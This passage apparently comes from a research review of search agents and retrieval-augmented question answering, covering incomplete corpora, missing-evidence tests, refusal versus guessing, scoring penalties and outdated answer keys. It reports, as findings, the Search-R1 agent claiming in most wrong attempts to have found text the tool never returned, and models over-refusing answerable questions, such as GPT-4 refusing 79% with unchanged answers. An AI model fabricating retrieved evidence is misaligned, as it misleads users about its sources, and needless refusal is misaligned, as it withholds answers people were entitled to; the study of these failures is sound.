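The Search-R1 counts also put limits on *g*. The agent must have been correct on 28% to 48% of its attempts at these questions, because it got 831 right every time and 866 right between one and seven times. The 25% in the worked example is therefore not an extreme assumption. Some of these successes may not be guesses from memory. A closed-book run on the same questions would help show how many were, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

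### What training on Wiki-18 costs

When tested on Wiki-fixed, agents trained on Wiki-18 scored lower than those trained on Wiki-fixed, by 5.8 points for Search-R1, 5.4 for IGPO, 3.1 for GiGPO and 2.1 for Tree-GRPO. Zhao and colleagues emphasise this loss of 2 to 6 points. The differences were smaller when the agents were tested on Wiki-18. Training on Wiki-18 lowered scores by 3.7 points for Search-R1, 4.1 for IGPO and 0.9 for GiGPO, and raised them by 0.2 points for Tree-GRPO. A researcher who used the incomplete corpus, Wiki-18, for both training and testing could therefore easily miss the loss.

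The ranking of the methods also changed. With Wiki-fixed for both stages, Search-R1 came first, followed by IGPO, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, and 4.9 points separated first from last. With Wiki-18 for both, the order was GiGPO, IGPO, Search-R1 and Tree-GRPO, and the spread was 1.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an incomplete corpus can hide real differences between methods. The narrower spread supports this, but the new order is weak evidence for it, because the top three with Wiki-18 were within 0.7 points of each other and the results seem to come from one training run per method and corpus. Repeating the training could well reorder them.

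They also conclude that the corpus matters more than the choice of training method. This is right at test time, when even the smallest drop, 6.8 points, exceeds the 4.9-point spread between methods. It is only partly right for training, because the corpus effect exceeds 4.9 points for Search-R1 and IGPO but not for the other two methods.

Other training choices had effects of similar size. Changing the format in which the agent writes its search requests lowered the Search-R1 score on Qwen3-8B from 49.49 to 42.40. Increasing the training batch from 32 questions to 512 lowered the Search-R1 score by 6.4 points and the IGPO score by 9.4. A gain of a few points can be attributed to a new training method only if all of these choices and the corpus are held constant.

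### Bad rewards or fewer useful questions?

The missing pages could have hurt training in two ways. The agent may have learned bad habits from the mixed results, or the unanswerable questions may simply have left it with fewer questions to learn from. To investigate, Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 unanswerable questions, retrained all four methods on the other 5,679, once with each corpus, and tested the resulting agents on Wiki-fixed.

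For three of the methods, the main text and the appendix differ on which score belongs to which training corpus, so the middle column of this table gives both scores as a range.

| Method | All 9,000 questions, Wiki-18 | 5,679 answerable questions, either corpus | All 9,000 questions, Wiki-fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.69 | 45.81–46.09 | 49.49 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 | 45.81–46.03 | 47.23 |
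| IGPO | 43.70 | 46.84–47.87 | 49.12 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.00–44.89 | 44.63 |

With only answerable questions, the choice of corpus changed the score by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The extra pages in Wiki-fixed therefore made little difference to training except by making more questions answerable.

Removing the unanswerable questions from training on Wiki-18 raised every method's score by 1.4 to 4.2 points. This is the best evidence that bad rewards do harm. If those questions had only been useless, removing them, more than a third of the training set, should have made little difference. The result also suggests that anyone who can't repair their corpus can easily raise scores by checking the training questions against it and deleting those without evidence.

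Repairing the corpus and keeping all 9,000 questions added another 3.4 to 3.7 points for Search-R1, 1.2 to 1.4 for GiGPO and 1.3 to 2.3 for IGPO. For Tree-GRPO, the change was between −0.3 and +0.6. On these figures, Search-R1 lost more accuracy from having fewer useful questions, while IGPO lost more from bad rewards. That would fit with IGPO scoring every search, including searches for missing pages, but the evidence is weak because each condition was run only once.

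The extra questions also made training longer, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from each. With 32 questions per batch, one pass through 9,000 questions takes about 281 batches, while 5,679 questions take about 177. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used 9,000, 15,000 or 45,000 different questions and kept the total amount of training about the same. The best scores were similar, which suggests that the number of distinct questions may not matter much by itself.

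Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily teach an agent to search better, even when the corpus is complete. On 2,000 unused questions, Zhao and colleagues compared the queries of trained agents with those that the untrained model wrote from the same search history. The Search-R1 agent's queries found 37.2% of the gold documents, against 41.7% for the untrained model's. Only the GiGPO agent's queries did better than the untrained model's, finding 49.6% against 40.0%. Some of the agents' gains from training must therefore come from something other than finding more gold documents at each step.

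### Removing one piece of evidence

Wiki-fixed adds pages to a corpus. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead deleted evidence from the text that the model reads, so the results don't depend on a retriever. They gave three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) the full context for each question, then deleted the evidence for one hop at a time. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of unrelated text. The table gives the three models' average accuracy.

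| Dataset | Questions | Full context | One piece of evidence deleted | Unrelated text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 300 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 |

Deleting unrelated text made almost no difference, so the losses of 22.0, 11.5 and 14.1 points come from the missing evidence. These losses are surprisingly small, given that every question was missing evidence supposedly needed to answer it. In the formula, *g* was between 65% and 75%.

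The deletions varied in severity. Tao and colleagues removed a whole gold paragraph for MuSiQue, but only the marked supporting sentences from one page for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The rest of that page could still reveal the answer.

Part of the remaining accuracy comes from the models' memory. Tao and colleagues rewrote the 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names, so that the models couldn't recall the answers, and added false trails to wrong answers. Deleting a piece of evidence then made a model fail 94.4% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 27.4% for the original questions.

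They tested the two changes separately on a sample of 73 questions. Rewriting the true chain with invented names raised the failure rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the false trails raised it to 91.3%. So even when the models couldn't have known the answer, they kept about two in five of their correct answers after the deletion, as long as the text offered no plausible alternatives. If a question asks for a museum and the context mentions only one, a model can pick it without following the chain.

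The Search-R1 agent lost more, 24.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, even though only some of the questions had missing pages. This may be because it was a much smaller model, which could probably answer fewer of the questions from memory. It also had to find the passages itself, and it could lose several whole pages at once. As models learn more of the facts in these old datasets, a missing page may well reduce accuracy less.

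Smaller experiments with a weaker model support this. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the five best keyword matches from each HotpotQA question's own set of paragraphs, then removed one passage. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 58.5% to 28.5%, a loss of 30 points (95% confidence interval 22.5 to 37.5). In a separate run with no passages, the model got 22% right, so losing one passage removed most of the benefit of retrieval. Removing a passage also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 69% to 48% on 100 HotpotQA questions, and Qwen3-8B's from 54% to 39% on 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

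These losses are probably larger than a random missing page would cause, because Jain and Vedam, where they could, removed a gold passage that the model had listed as used. They also tried replacing the passage with one that did not support the answer. This is closer to a real search, where the next-best result takes the missing page's place. With replacement, accuracy on the 200 HotpotQA questions was 27.0%, almost the same as with simple removal.

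### Losing one page or both

Losing one of two pages may not be as bad as losing both, a difference the formula leaves out because it counts each question as either answerable or not. Jain and Vedam compared the two losses on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two gold passages. Removing the first passage lowered the F1 score by 0.205 on average, removing the second by 0.186, and removing both by 0.493.

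Removing both passages has a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects, mainly because either passage is sometimes enough on its own. For 13.7% of the questions, the model could still answer with either passage removed, but not with both removed. One question asked for a book series, and either the page on *Animorphs* or the page on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* was enough to identify it.

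For about 80% of the questions, though, removing both passages was no worse than removing the more important one alone. This suggests that one page often matters far more than the other, so two corpora with the same coverage could produce different scores depending on which pages they lack. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 51 questions.

### Removing all the evidence

The most severe test for search agents is to delete every relevant document from the index and leave the search tool working. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with the collection from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which was made for difficult web-research questions. Human annotators had marked the documents that support each clue in a question. Documents that contain the final answer are labelled "gold", a narrower meaning than in HotpotQA. The test removed both the supporting and the gold documents, and kept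 irrelevant documents and misleading near-matches.

In the closed-book test, six models, all released by Chinese companies, answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they could search the index with the evidence removed, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5's score fell the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%. A closed-book score is therefore not a safe estimate of *g*, because a system can do worse when it searches unhelpful documents than when it doesn't search at all.

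The instructions may explain some of the difference. In the closed-book prompt, models were told to make their best guess when uncertain, whereas in the default search prompt they were told to investigate rigorously and cross-check sources. The comparison also has no scores for the same models with the complete index, so it doesn't show how many points they lost because documents were deleted.

Instructions can even reduce *g* almost to zero. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), most models answered "Unanswerable" when given MuSiQue questions without documents. The paper takes their near-zero accuracy as confirmation that they rely on documents, not memorised knowledge. But a model may refuse a question it could answer, and a prompt asking for a best guess might have given a very different result.

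The subject of the documents matters too. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, measured accuracy on questions for which the models had not received complete evidence. Accuracy was zero on PubLayNet, a collection of pages from biomedical papers, and between 35% and 71% on collections of prominent documents. They attribute the accuracy on prominent documents to parametric memory. A benchmark built from well-known pages can therefore make missing evidence look much less harmful than it would be in a private or specialist collection.

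## What does a system do when the evidence is not in the corpus?

A system that can't find the evidence can answer correctly from parametric memory, answer wrongly, refuse to answer (or "abstain"), or keep searching until it reaches its search limit. Accuracy counts only the correct answers, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals and unfinished searches. This difference matters to users because they know to look elsewhere after a refusal but usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

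Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, measured this by giving agents the same questions twice. In one run, the agents searched all of Wiki-18. In the other, a filter hid every passage from the question's gold articles and any other passage containing the answer, so a correct answer had to come from memory. Agents could search up to eight times before being prompted for a final answer. The table gives percentages for 300 bridge questions from HotpotQA. The "no answer" column is what remains after subtracting the other three outcomes.

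| Agent | Correct from memory | Wrong | Refused | No answer | Correct with evidence in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 | 84.3 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 0.3 | 32.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 48.7 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.3 | 47.7 | 2.3 | 21.7 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.3 | 49.7 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 58.3 |
| Search-R1 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.3 |

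A wrong answer was the most common outcome for every agent. The true rates of wrong answers are somewhat lower, because string matching marks some correct answers as wrong. Across the agents and both datasets in the study, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. A search tool returns its best matches even when none is useful, so a missing page still produces a normal-looking list of results.

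The stronger Claude models refused to answer far less often than Haiku. They also gave more correct answers, but even Opus was wrong more often than right.

The training results of Zhao and colleagues imply 28% to 48% for questions without gold documents, far above Search-R1's 3%. Their agent used a different base model and was answering its own training questions. Chandradevan and colleagues also excluded yes/no answers, numbers and very short answers, and hid other pages that contained the answer. These choices may account for much of the difference.

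An agent can also answer but warn that its search might be incomplete. *MExAS* (2026), which tests whether agents can search a collection exhaustively, checked whether they gave this warning in their final messages. Claude Opus 5.5 did in 72 of 100 runs, and OpenAI's Codex agents did in 16 of 200.

### Why exact match rewards guessing

Exact match scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the corpus contains the evidence needed to answer 60 of them. Systems A and B each get 36 of those 60 right and 24 wrong. On the other 40, A guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong, while B refuses every time. A's exact match score is therefore 46%, and B's is 36%.

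| Penalty for a wrong answer | System A (guesses) | System B (refuses) |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in exact match | 46 | 36 |
| ¼ point | 46 − 13.5 = 32.5 | 36 − 6 = 30 |
| 1 point | 46 − 54 = −8 | 36 − 24 = 12 |

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *w* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 20% for a penalty of ¼ point and 50% for a penalty of 1 point. System A's guesses are right 25% of the time, so on average they gain points under the first penalty and lose points under the second.

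The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the answer does, which varies by use. On the HotpotQA questions with hidden evidence, Opus 5.5 scores 41.3 without a penalty and −8.4 with a 1-point penalty. A system that refused all of them would score zero either way.

### MuSiQue's paired questions

Another approach is to label each question as answerable or unanswerable and give credit for telling the two apart. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) gave each question a twin with the same wording but different paragraphs. They chose one step of the question at random and made sure that none of the twin's 20 paragraphs contained the answer to that step. For "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", this could mean leaving out every paragraph that mentions Sam Nujoma, the first president.

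Each pair received one score. A model got zero if it misjudged whether the evidence was sufficient for either twin. Otherwise, it got its F1 score on the answerable twin. A model that always answered or always refused therefore scored zero.

The best model fell from 52.3 on the ordinary test to 34.8 on the pairs. Some of this drop comes from the stricter scoring. A model that could read only one paragraph fell from 35.7 to 2.3, which suggests that many of its ordinary points came from shortcuts. These were small models trained on the dataset, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. One of the researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45, so the labels aren't perfect either.

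The test can also penalise a modern language model for a correct answer. The model may have learned from its training data who succeeded Sam Nujoma, but giving the name would count as an error when the paragraphs don't contain it.

### NeoQA's invented news

In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using fictional events. They had GPT-4o write 15 timelines of ten events each, then news articles and questions about them. Every question has seven options: the correct answer, five wrong ones and "unanswerable". To create a gap in the evidence, they withheld the articles containing one of the needed facts and kept the rest.

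They tested seven open models, the largest with slightly over 32 billion parameters, and ran GPT-4 Turbo on a sample of 499 items. The table shows results for multi-hop questions, in percent.

| Model | Correct with full evidence | Chose "unanswerable" with evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3 small (7B) | 80.5 | 10.2 |
| Phi3.5 MoE | 82.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 76.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 79.4 | 41.7 |
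| GPT-4 Turbo (sample) | 88 | 25.3 |

Models that answered well did not always detect when evidence was missing. Glockner and colleagues combine the two abilities in one score, 2*au*/(*a* + *u*), where *a* is accuracy on answerable items and *u* on unanswerable ones. The best score across all question types was 53.2, for Qwen2.5 (32B). Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects and lowered this model's score to 48.2.

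The models had the most trouble noticing when a bridge fact was missing. One question asks what the author of an investigative piece, linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal, questioned about a certification programme. One article supplies the bridge fact, that the author is Selvia Renek, and another reports that Renek doubted the programme was robust enough. Without the first article, nothing connects Renek to the hashtag, but her doubts are still the obvious answer. When a bridge fact was missing, 70% to 91% of the models' errors were answers given as if nothing were missing. An ordinary benchmark would mark those answers correct. Search agents may meet this case less often, because they are less likely to find the second article without the bridge fact.

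Irrelevant articles made performance worse, and the first 20 caused most of the decline. This matters for large corpora, where a search nearly always returns something on a similar topic.

A model can't recall answers about invented events, but it can still guess them better than chance. Without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of multi-hop questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. Glockner and colleagues suspect that it did so well because a similar model wrote the dataset.

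### When the retrieved text is not enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied ordinary retrieval results instead of creating gaps. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Checking this doesn't require the reference answer, so a deployed system can do it.

They labelled 115 difficult examples by hand and judged the context insufficient in 52. The models responded to those 52 as follows, in percent.

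| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

Each example is worth almost 2 points, so the ranking is uncertain. Better retrieval alone would not remove all the errors, because the models were also wrong on 3% to 25% of the examples with sufficient context.

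For larger samples, Joren and colleagues labelled the contexts with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched the human labels 93% of the time. The three strongest models correctly answered 38% to 61% of the HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions with context that Gemini had labelled insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute this mostly to the models' memory, but also list guesses on yes/no questions, partial evidence and labelling errors.

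Labelling errors may explain more of it than they suggest, at least on MuSiQue. Gemini labelled 55% of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient, although the dataset's makers had included the supporting paragraphs. Bänziger and colleagues found an unsupported link in only 15% of the MuSiQue questions they checked, so Gemini probably mislabelled many contexts that contained the evidence.

Retrieval also made models refuse less. The refusal rate fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures seem to come from FreshQA, a dataset of time-sensitive questions where 77% of the retrieved contexts were sufficient. Many of the lost refusals were therefore probably unnecessary, because the retrieved context contained enough information to answer the question.

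### Questions that no corpus can answer

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests refusal over several rounds of search. Its 889 questions are unanswerable in themselves, so adding pages to the corpus would not help. Of these, 486 contain a false premise, 317 have no known answer (for example, who will win a future World Cup), and 86 are too vague to have a single answer.

They attached each flawed question to a chain of real Wikipedia links, placing the flaw at the start, middle or end. Of 89 questions checked by hand, 80 met the main quality criteria.

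Ten models answered the questions with and without a search tool, which returned three documents per query from a 2018 Wikipedia snapshot. The models could search up to eight times, and the prompt did not mention refusing. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason. GLM-5.1, one of the ten, also graded the responses and agreed with human annotators on 75 of 86.

| Model | Correct refusals without search | Correct refusals with search | Wrong answers without search | Wrong answers with search | Budget ran out |
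|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 47.4 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 68.8 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6 | 17.0 | 64.2 | 35.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4 | 16.2 | 47.2 | 26.1 | 54.8 |

With search, the highest rate of correct refusals was 42.9%, and nine of the ten models refused correctly less often than they did without it. Xie, Sun and colleagues conclude that search turns correct refusals into failures more often than it turns failures into correct refusals. Their results support this, but the reason differs between models. Eight of the ten gave fewer wrong answers with search, and in many cases where they no longer refused correctly, they had kept searching until the budget ran out. Chandradevan and colleagues asked for a final answer at that point, but Xie, Sun and colleagues did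 not. If they had, some of these runs might have ended in correct refusals and others in wrong answers.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, also found that search reduces refusals of questions with the same three kinds of flaw. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Refusals of unanswerable questions fell by about 6 points, but more than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. For the other eight, the average refusal rate fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

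These results apply only partly to gaps in a corpus. When a page is missing, the question still has an answer, and "I couldn't find it" is a good reason to refuse, but that reason would be too vague for *HopRefusalBench*. A false premise is also easier to catch than a missing page, because a retrieved page may contradict the premise, while nothing retrieved shows that a page is missing. Questions with unknown answers are the closest match to a corpus gap. Correct refusals ranged from 11% to 27% on these questions, compared with 17% to 59% on those with false premises.

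The flaw's position probably matters for corpus gaps too. With search, the best model refused correctly on 55% of questions with the flaw at the end, but only 31% with it in the middle and 30% at the start. NeoQA reports a similar pattern for missing bridge facts. Models tend not to stop when the rest of the chain looks sound.

Xie, Sun and colleagues had built the chains from KILT's 2019 Wikipedia but searched a 2018 snapshot, so they repeated the test of their best model with a 2019 snapshot. Correct refusals rose from 42.9% to 44.4%, or about 14 more questions, and wrong answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.8%. They conclude that the mismatch doesn't drive their main findings. That is reasonable for this model, which rarely ran out of searches, but models that often do might be more sensitive to the mismatch. The result doesn't show how the mismatch affects ordinary questions, where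 newer pages can supply the answer.

### What the remedies gain and cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to refuse to answer when it lacks evidence. Another is to have the search tool report that it found nothing relevant instead of returning irrelevant passages. In the table, the refusal column covers questions the system should refuse, and the last column covers answerable ones. All figures are percentages.

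| Remedy | Tested on | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence | Opus 5.5, HotpotQA | 2.0 → 20.0 | 58.3 → 61.7 |
| Examples of good refusals in the prompt | Average of six models, flawed questions | 50.2 → 63.4 | 71.4 → 69.6 |
| Model judges whether the question is answerable first | Average of six models, flawed questions | 50.2 → 61.5 | 71.4 → 69.9 |
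| Search tool reports a miss, using keyword-match scores | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 12.3 → 25.7 | 28.0 → 28.3 |
| Search tool reports a miss, using a language model as judge | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 12.3 → 57.0 | 28.0 → 27.0 |
| Search tool reports a miss, with perfect detection | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 12.3 → 97.3 | 28.0 → 28.0 |

The HotpotQA rows come from Chandradevan and colleagues and the others from Xie, Gopinath and colleagues. The losses look small, but the last column leaves out correct answers from memory. With the instruction, Opus's refusals on questions without evidence rose by 18 points, while its correct answers from memory fell by 12.3 points and its wrong answers by 5.7. On Natural Questions, refusals rose by 21 points and correct answers from memory fell by 19.4. So most of the added refusals replaced correct answers. Users who want only answers that a source supports may accept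 that.

Telling a model that its search found nothing reliable makes some models refuse to answer much more often but has little effect on others. When these failed searches were detected perfectly, the message raised refusals from 24% to 84% on average for the two Qwen models and Haiku, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Search-R1 almost never refused, and 72% of its wrong attempts included a claim to have found something that the tool had never returned. Its training rewarded correct answers, including guesses from memory, but never rewarded refusals.

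Detection is also far from perfect. The language model judge reported at least one miss on 34% of HotpotQA questions whose evidence was in the index. As a result, accuracy fell by only 1 point for Qwen3-8B but by 8 points for Qwen3-32B, from 32% to 24%.

Models sometimes answer correctly even when the context looks insufficient, so refusing in every such case would discard correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and refused when the combined score fell below a threshold. This raised accuracy on answered questions by up to 2% to 10% over using confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset, but gave no benefit for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue. Users can raise the threshold to make answers more reliable, though the system then answers fewer questions.

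They tried to train a model to refuse, but the attempt failed. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, with 400 of the answers replaced by "I don't know". On MuSiQue, correct answers fell from 28.8% to 23.0%, and refusals fell from 11.8% to about 2%. The other 1,600 examples may have taught the model to answer every time. The training run was short and its results were unstable, so it is weak evidence that training can't teach a model to refuse. Training with a higher reward for a refusal than for a wrong answer would be a better test.

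Falling back to another source is the only one of these remedies that can supply the missing fact. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching different data sources until it has sufficient context. Live web search could also serve as a fallback. A perfect fallback could improve accuracy as much as restoring the hidden pages did, which was by 45 points for Haiku 4.5, from 9.3% to 54.0%, but by only 17 points for Opus 5.5, which could already answer many of the questions without them. A fallback also makes false alarms less harmful, because wrongly reporting that evidence is missing then leads to an extra search instead of a lost answer.

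## What happens when the question, the corpus and the answer key have different dates?

The experiments on missing evidence treat the answer key as correct. For a fact that changes, four dates decide whether an answer is true and whether it earns a point:

- **The question date** is the date for which the answer should be true. Most questions don't state it, and people usually mean the day they ask.
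- **The corpus date** is the day on which somebody saved the snapshot.
- **The key date** is the day on which annotators wrote the reference answers.
- **The training date** is the day on which the model's training data end.

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) analyses the dates of the question, corpus and training. It requires an answer key that is correct on the question date, which old benchmarks often lack.

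### One player, several errors

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the ice hockey player Jordan Harris. His Wikipedia page listed his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and the Boston Bruins in July 2025. Suppose someone asks on 16 July 2025 which team he plays for. The table shows what happens if parts of the test date from September 2024 instead, assuming the system finds his page.

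| Out of date | Likely answer | True in July 2025? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Boston | Yes | Right |
| Corpus | Columbus | No | Wrong |
| Answer key | Boston | Yes | Wrong |
| Corpus and answer key | Columbus | No | Right |
| Training data | Boston from the page, or Columbus from memory | Depends on the answer | Right for Boston, wrong for Columbus |

If only the answer key is out of date, a correct current answer is marked wrong. If the corpus is equally out of date, the system's answers match the key and the score looks normal, but a user who asks for a player's current team, for example, would get the wrong one.

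The question can also concern a date earlier than both the corpus and the answer key. If someone asks in July 2025 which team Harris played for on 1 September 2024, the system has to find a former team on a page that gives Boston as the current one. Wikipedia often lists former teams in the infobox, but Wiki-18 doesn't include infoboxes.

A system answering a multi-hop question can also err by combining facts from different dates. Asked who coaches Harris's team, a model may remember that the team is Columbus, then look up Columbus's coach in a current corpus. If Harris has since left Columbus and Columbus has changed coach, the answer is wrong for both dates.

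For the question about Robert Griffin III, the answer key lists him as having no team, while the corpus has him at the Baltimore Ravens. *Lost in the Middle* attributes the mismatch to the Ravens releasing him after the corpus was dumped and before the answers were annotated. That order is doubtful, because Natural Questions dates from 2018 and the dump from 20 December of that year, so it is unclear whether the key or the corpus is older. If the key is older, a system that answers "Baltimore Ravens" is marked wrong for using newer information.

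*Lost in the Middle* also repeated its experiments on unambiguous questions only and found similar results. This is reassuring for its own comparisons. They all used the same corpus and answer key, so a bad reference answer could affect every score in much the same way. Comparisons between papers are less reliable. One dump can't match the dates of several datasets' answer keys, which is partly why Asai and colleagues warned in 2019 against using one dump for several datasets. But if two papers use different dumps for the same dataset, two equally good systems can give different answers about a player's team, and at most one will match the key.

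### What a new corpus fixed

For *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), crowd workers labelled about 9,000 questions from four datasets by whether their answers change over time. In some datasets, up to 30% of the questions had answers that change. For such questions from Natural Questions, workers also wrote down the current answer, the previous one and the date each became true. Many of the previous answers had been correct for about a year.

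Zhang and Choi then tested the dense retriever and reader used with Wiki-18, which were trained on Natural Questions, against an answer key for February 2021. They scored the answers by exact match.

| System | Corpus | Answer unchanged since 2018 (267 questions) | Answer changed since 2018 (209 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | December 2018 | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| Original training | February 2021 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
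| Further training on newer answers | February 2021 | 28.1 | 17.2 |
| Closed-book model | None | 28.8 | 5.3 |

With the new corpus, the system answered nine more of the changed questions correctly, but two fewer of the others. After further training, it answered another 12 of the changed questions correctly. The old training data had therefore been limiting the system's accuracy even when it could search current pages.

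With the new corpus alone, accuracy was still 15 points lower on changed questions than on unchanged ones. Dates may not explain all of that gap. Zhang and Choi found that questions with answers in tables are more often time-dependent, and a text-only corpus leaves out tables. Exact match also understates every system's accuracy; the researchers scored only 57% when they answered 100 dated questions themselves.

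A 2023 paper measures the effect of changing only the answer key. It uses 322 time-dependent questions, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. The system with the 2018 corpus scored 37.9% against the 2018 answers and 17.1% against the 2021 answers. Its responses were the same both times, so the 21-point difference comes entirely from the key. Switching to a 2021 corpus raised the score against the 2021 answers to only 19.6%, which is about eight more correct responses.

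### Predicting how long a fact will last

A system that can't update its facts can at least withhold those that have probably expired. Zhang and Choi built a three-step filter to do this.

1. The question-answering system gives an answer and a confidence, *c*.
2. A second model turns the answer into a statement and estimates how long such a fact lasts. It spreads its probability over 13 durations, from seconds to centuries.
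3. The program multiplies *c* by the probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the gap between the training date and the question date.

In symbols, with *d* for the fact's duration and *m* for the gap:

adjusted confidence = *c* · P(*d* ≥ *m*)

Suppose the system is 80% confident about a player's team, and the second model estimates a 30% chance that a player stays with a team for three years or more. After a three-year gap, the adjusted confidence is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. The system withholds any answer whose adjusted confidence is below a chosen threshold.

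Zhang and Choi set a confidence threshold so that 55% of the answers above it were correct in 2018. With the same threshold in 2021, only 22.4% of the retrieval system's answers above it were correct. Adjusting the confidence raised this share to 43.5%, while switching to the 2021 corpus without this adjustment raised it only to 25.4%. The adjustment helped a closed-book model much less, raising the share from 27.2% to 29.3%, but it roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy for both systems.

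The predictions also determined when to search. The closed-book model answered from memory unless the fact was at least 50% likely to have changed, in which case the retrieval system searched the 2021 corpus. This combination scored 20.5%, compared with 19.6% for searching every time. It answered only about three more questions correctly, but it needed retrieval for less than half of all the questions.

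One weakness is that the formula ignores when a fact became true. The statement that Athens hosted the last Summer Olympics holds for four years from 2004. If a model's training data end in 2007 and someone asks in 2009, the gap is only two years, so the system does not lower its confidence in an answer that stopped being true in 2008.

Refusing every question that might have a new answer excludes too many questions whose answers haven't changed. When Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4, it refused 95% of the questions with changed answers and 79% of those with unchanged answers.

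### PAT-Questions: asking about the present

*PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark whose answer key anyone can update. It has 6,172 questions about the present, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo currently plays for, and 3,290 of them need two hops. Each question comes with a database query that retrieves the answer from Wikidata. Rerunning the queries updates the key, as long as Wikidata itself is current.

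A two-hop question might ask who coaches Ronaldo's current team. Both the team and its coach can change, so updating the answer key requires finding his new team before looking up the coach. Otherwise, the new key would name the current coach of his old team. Models can also give two outdated facts that are consistent with each other. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 answered Manchester United and Ole Gunnar Solskjær, while Mistral-7B answered Real Madrid and José Mourinho.

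Meem and colleagues made answer keys for December 2021 and December 2023. They tested five language models with and without pages from a Google search in January 2024. The table gives GPT-3.5's results in percent. Their "exact match" measure is looser than usual because it also accepts a longer response that contains the reference answer.

| Pages supplied | Key | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
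| None | December 2021 | 13.6 | 9.7 |
| None | December 2023 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Current pages | December 2021 | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| Current pages | December 2023 | 15.5 | 7.6 |

Current pages helped GPT-3.5 answer one-hop questions but not two-hop ones. Poor search explains much of this. The top five results had a recall of only 15.4% on two-hop questions, so the model usually read pages that lacked the evidence it needed.

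With current pages, GPT-3.5 also matched the old key slightly more often than the new one on two-hop questions. Three of the four other models did the same, and the fourth matched both keys equally often. Meem and colleagues point out that some answers had not changed since 2021, but those answers match both keys, so they can't explain higher scores on the old one. The models may still have been using outdated facts from memory, though the differences are only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

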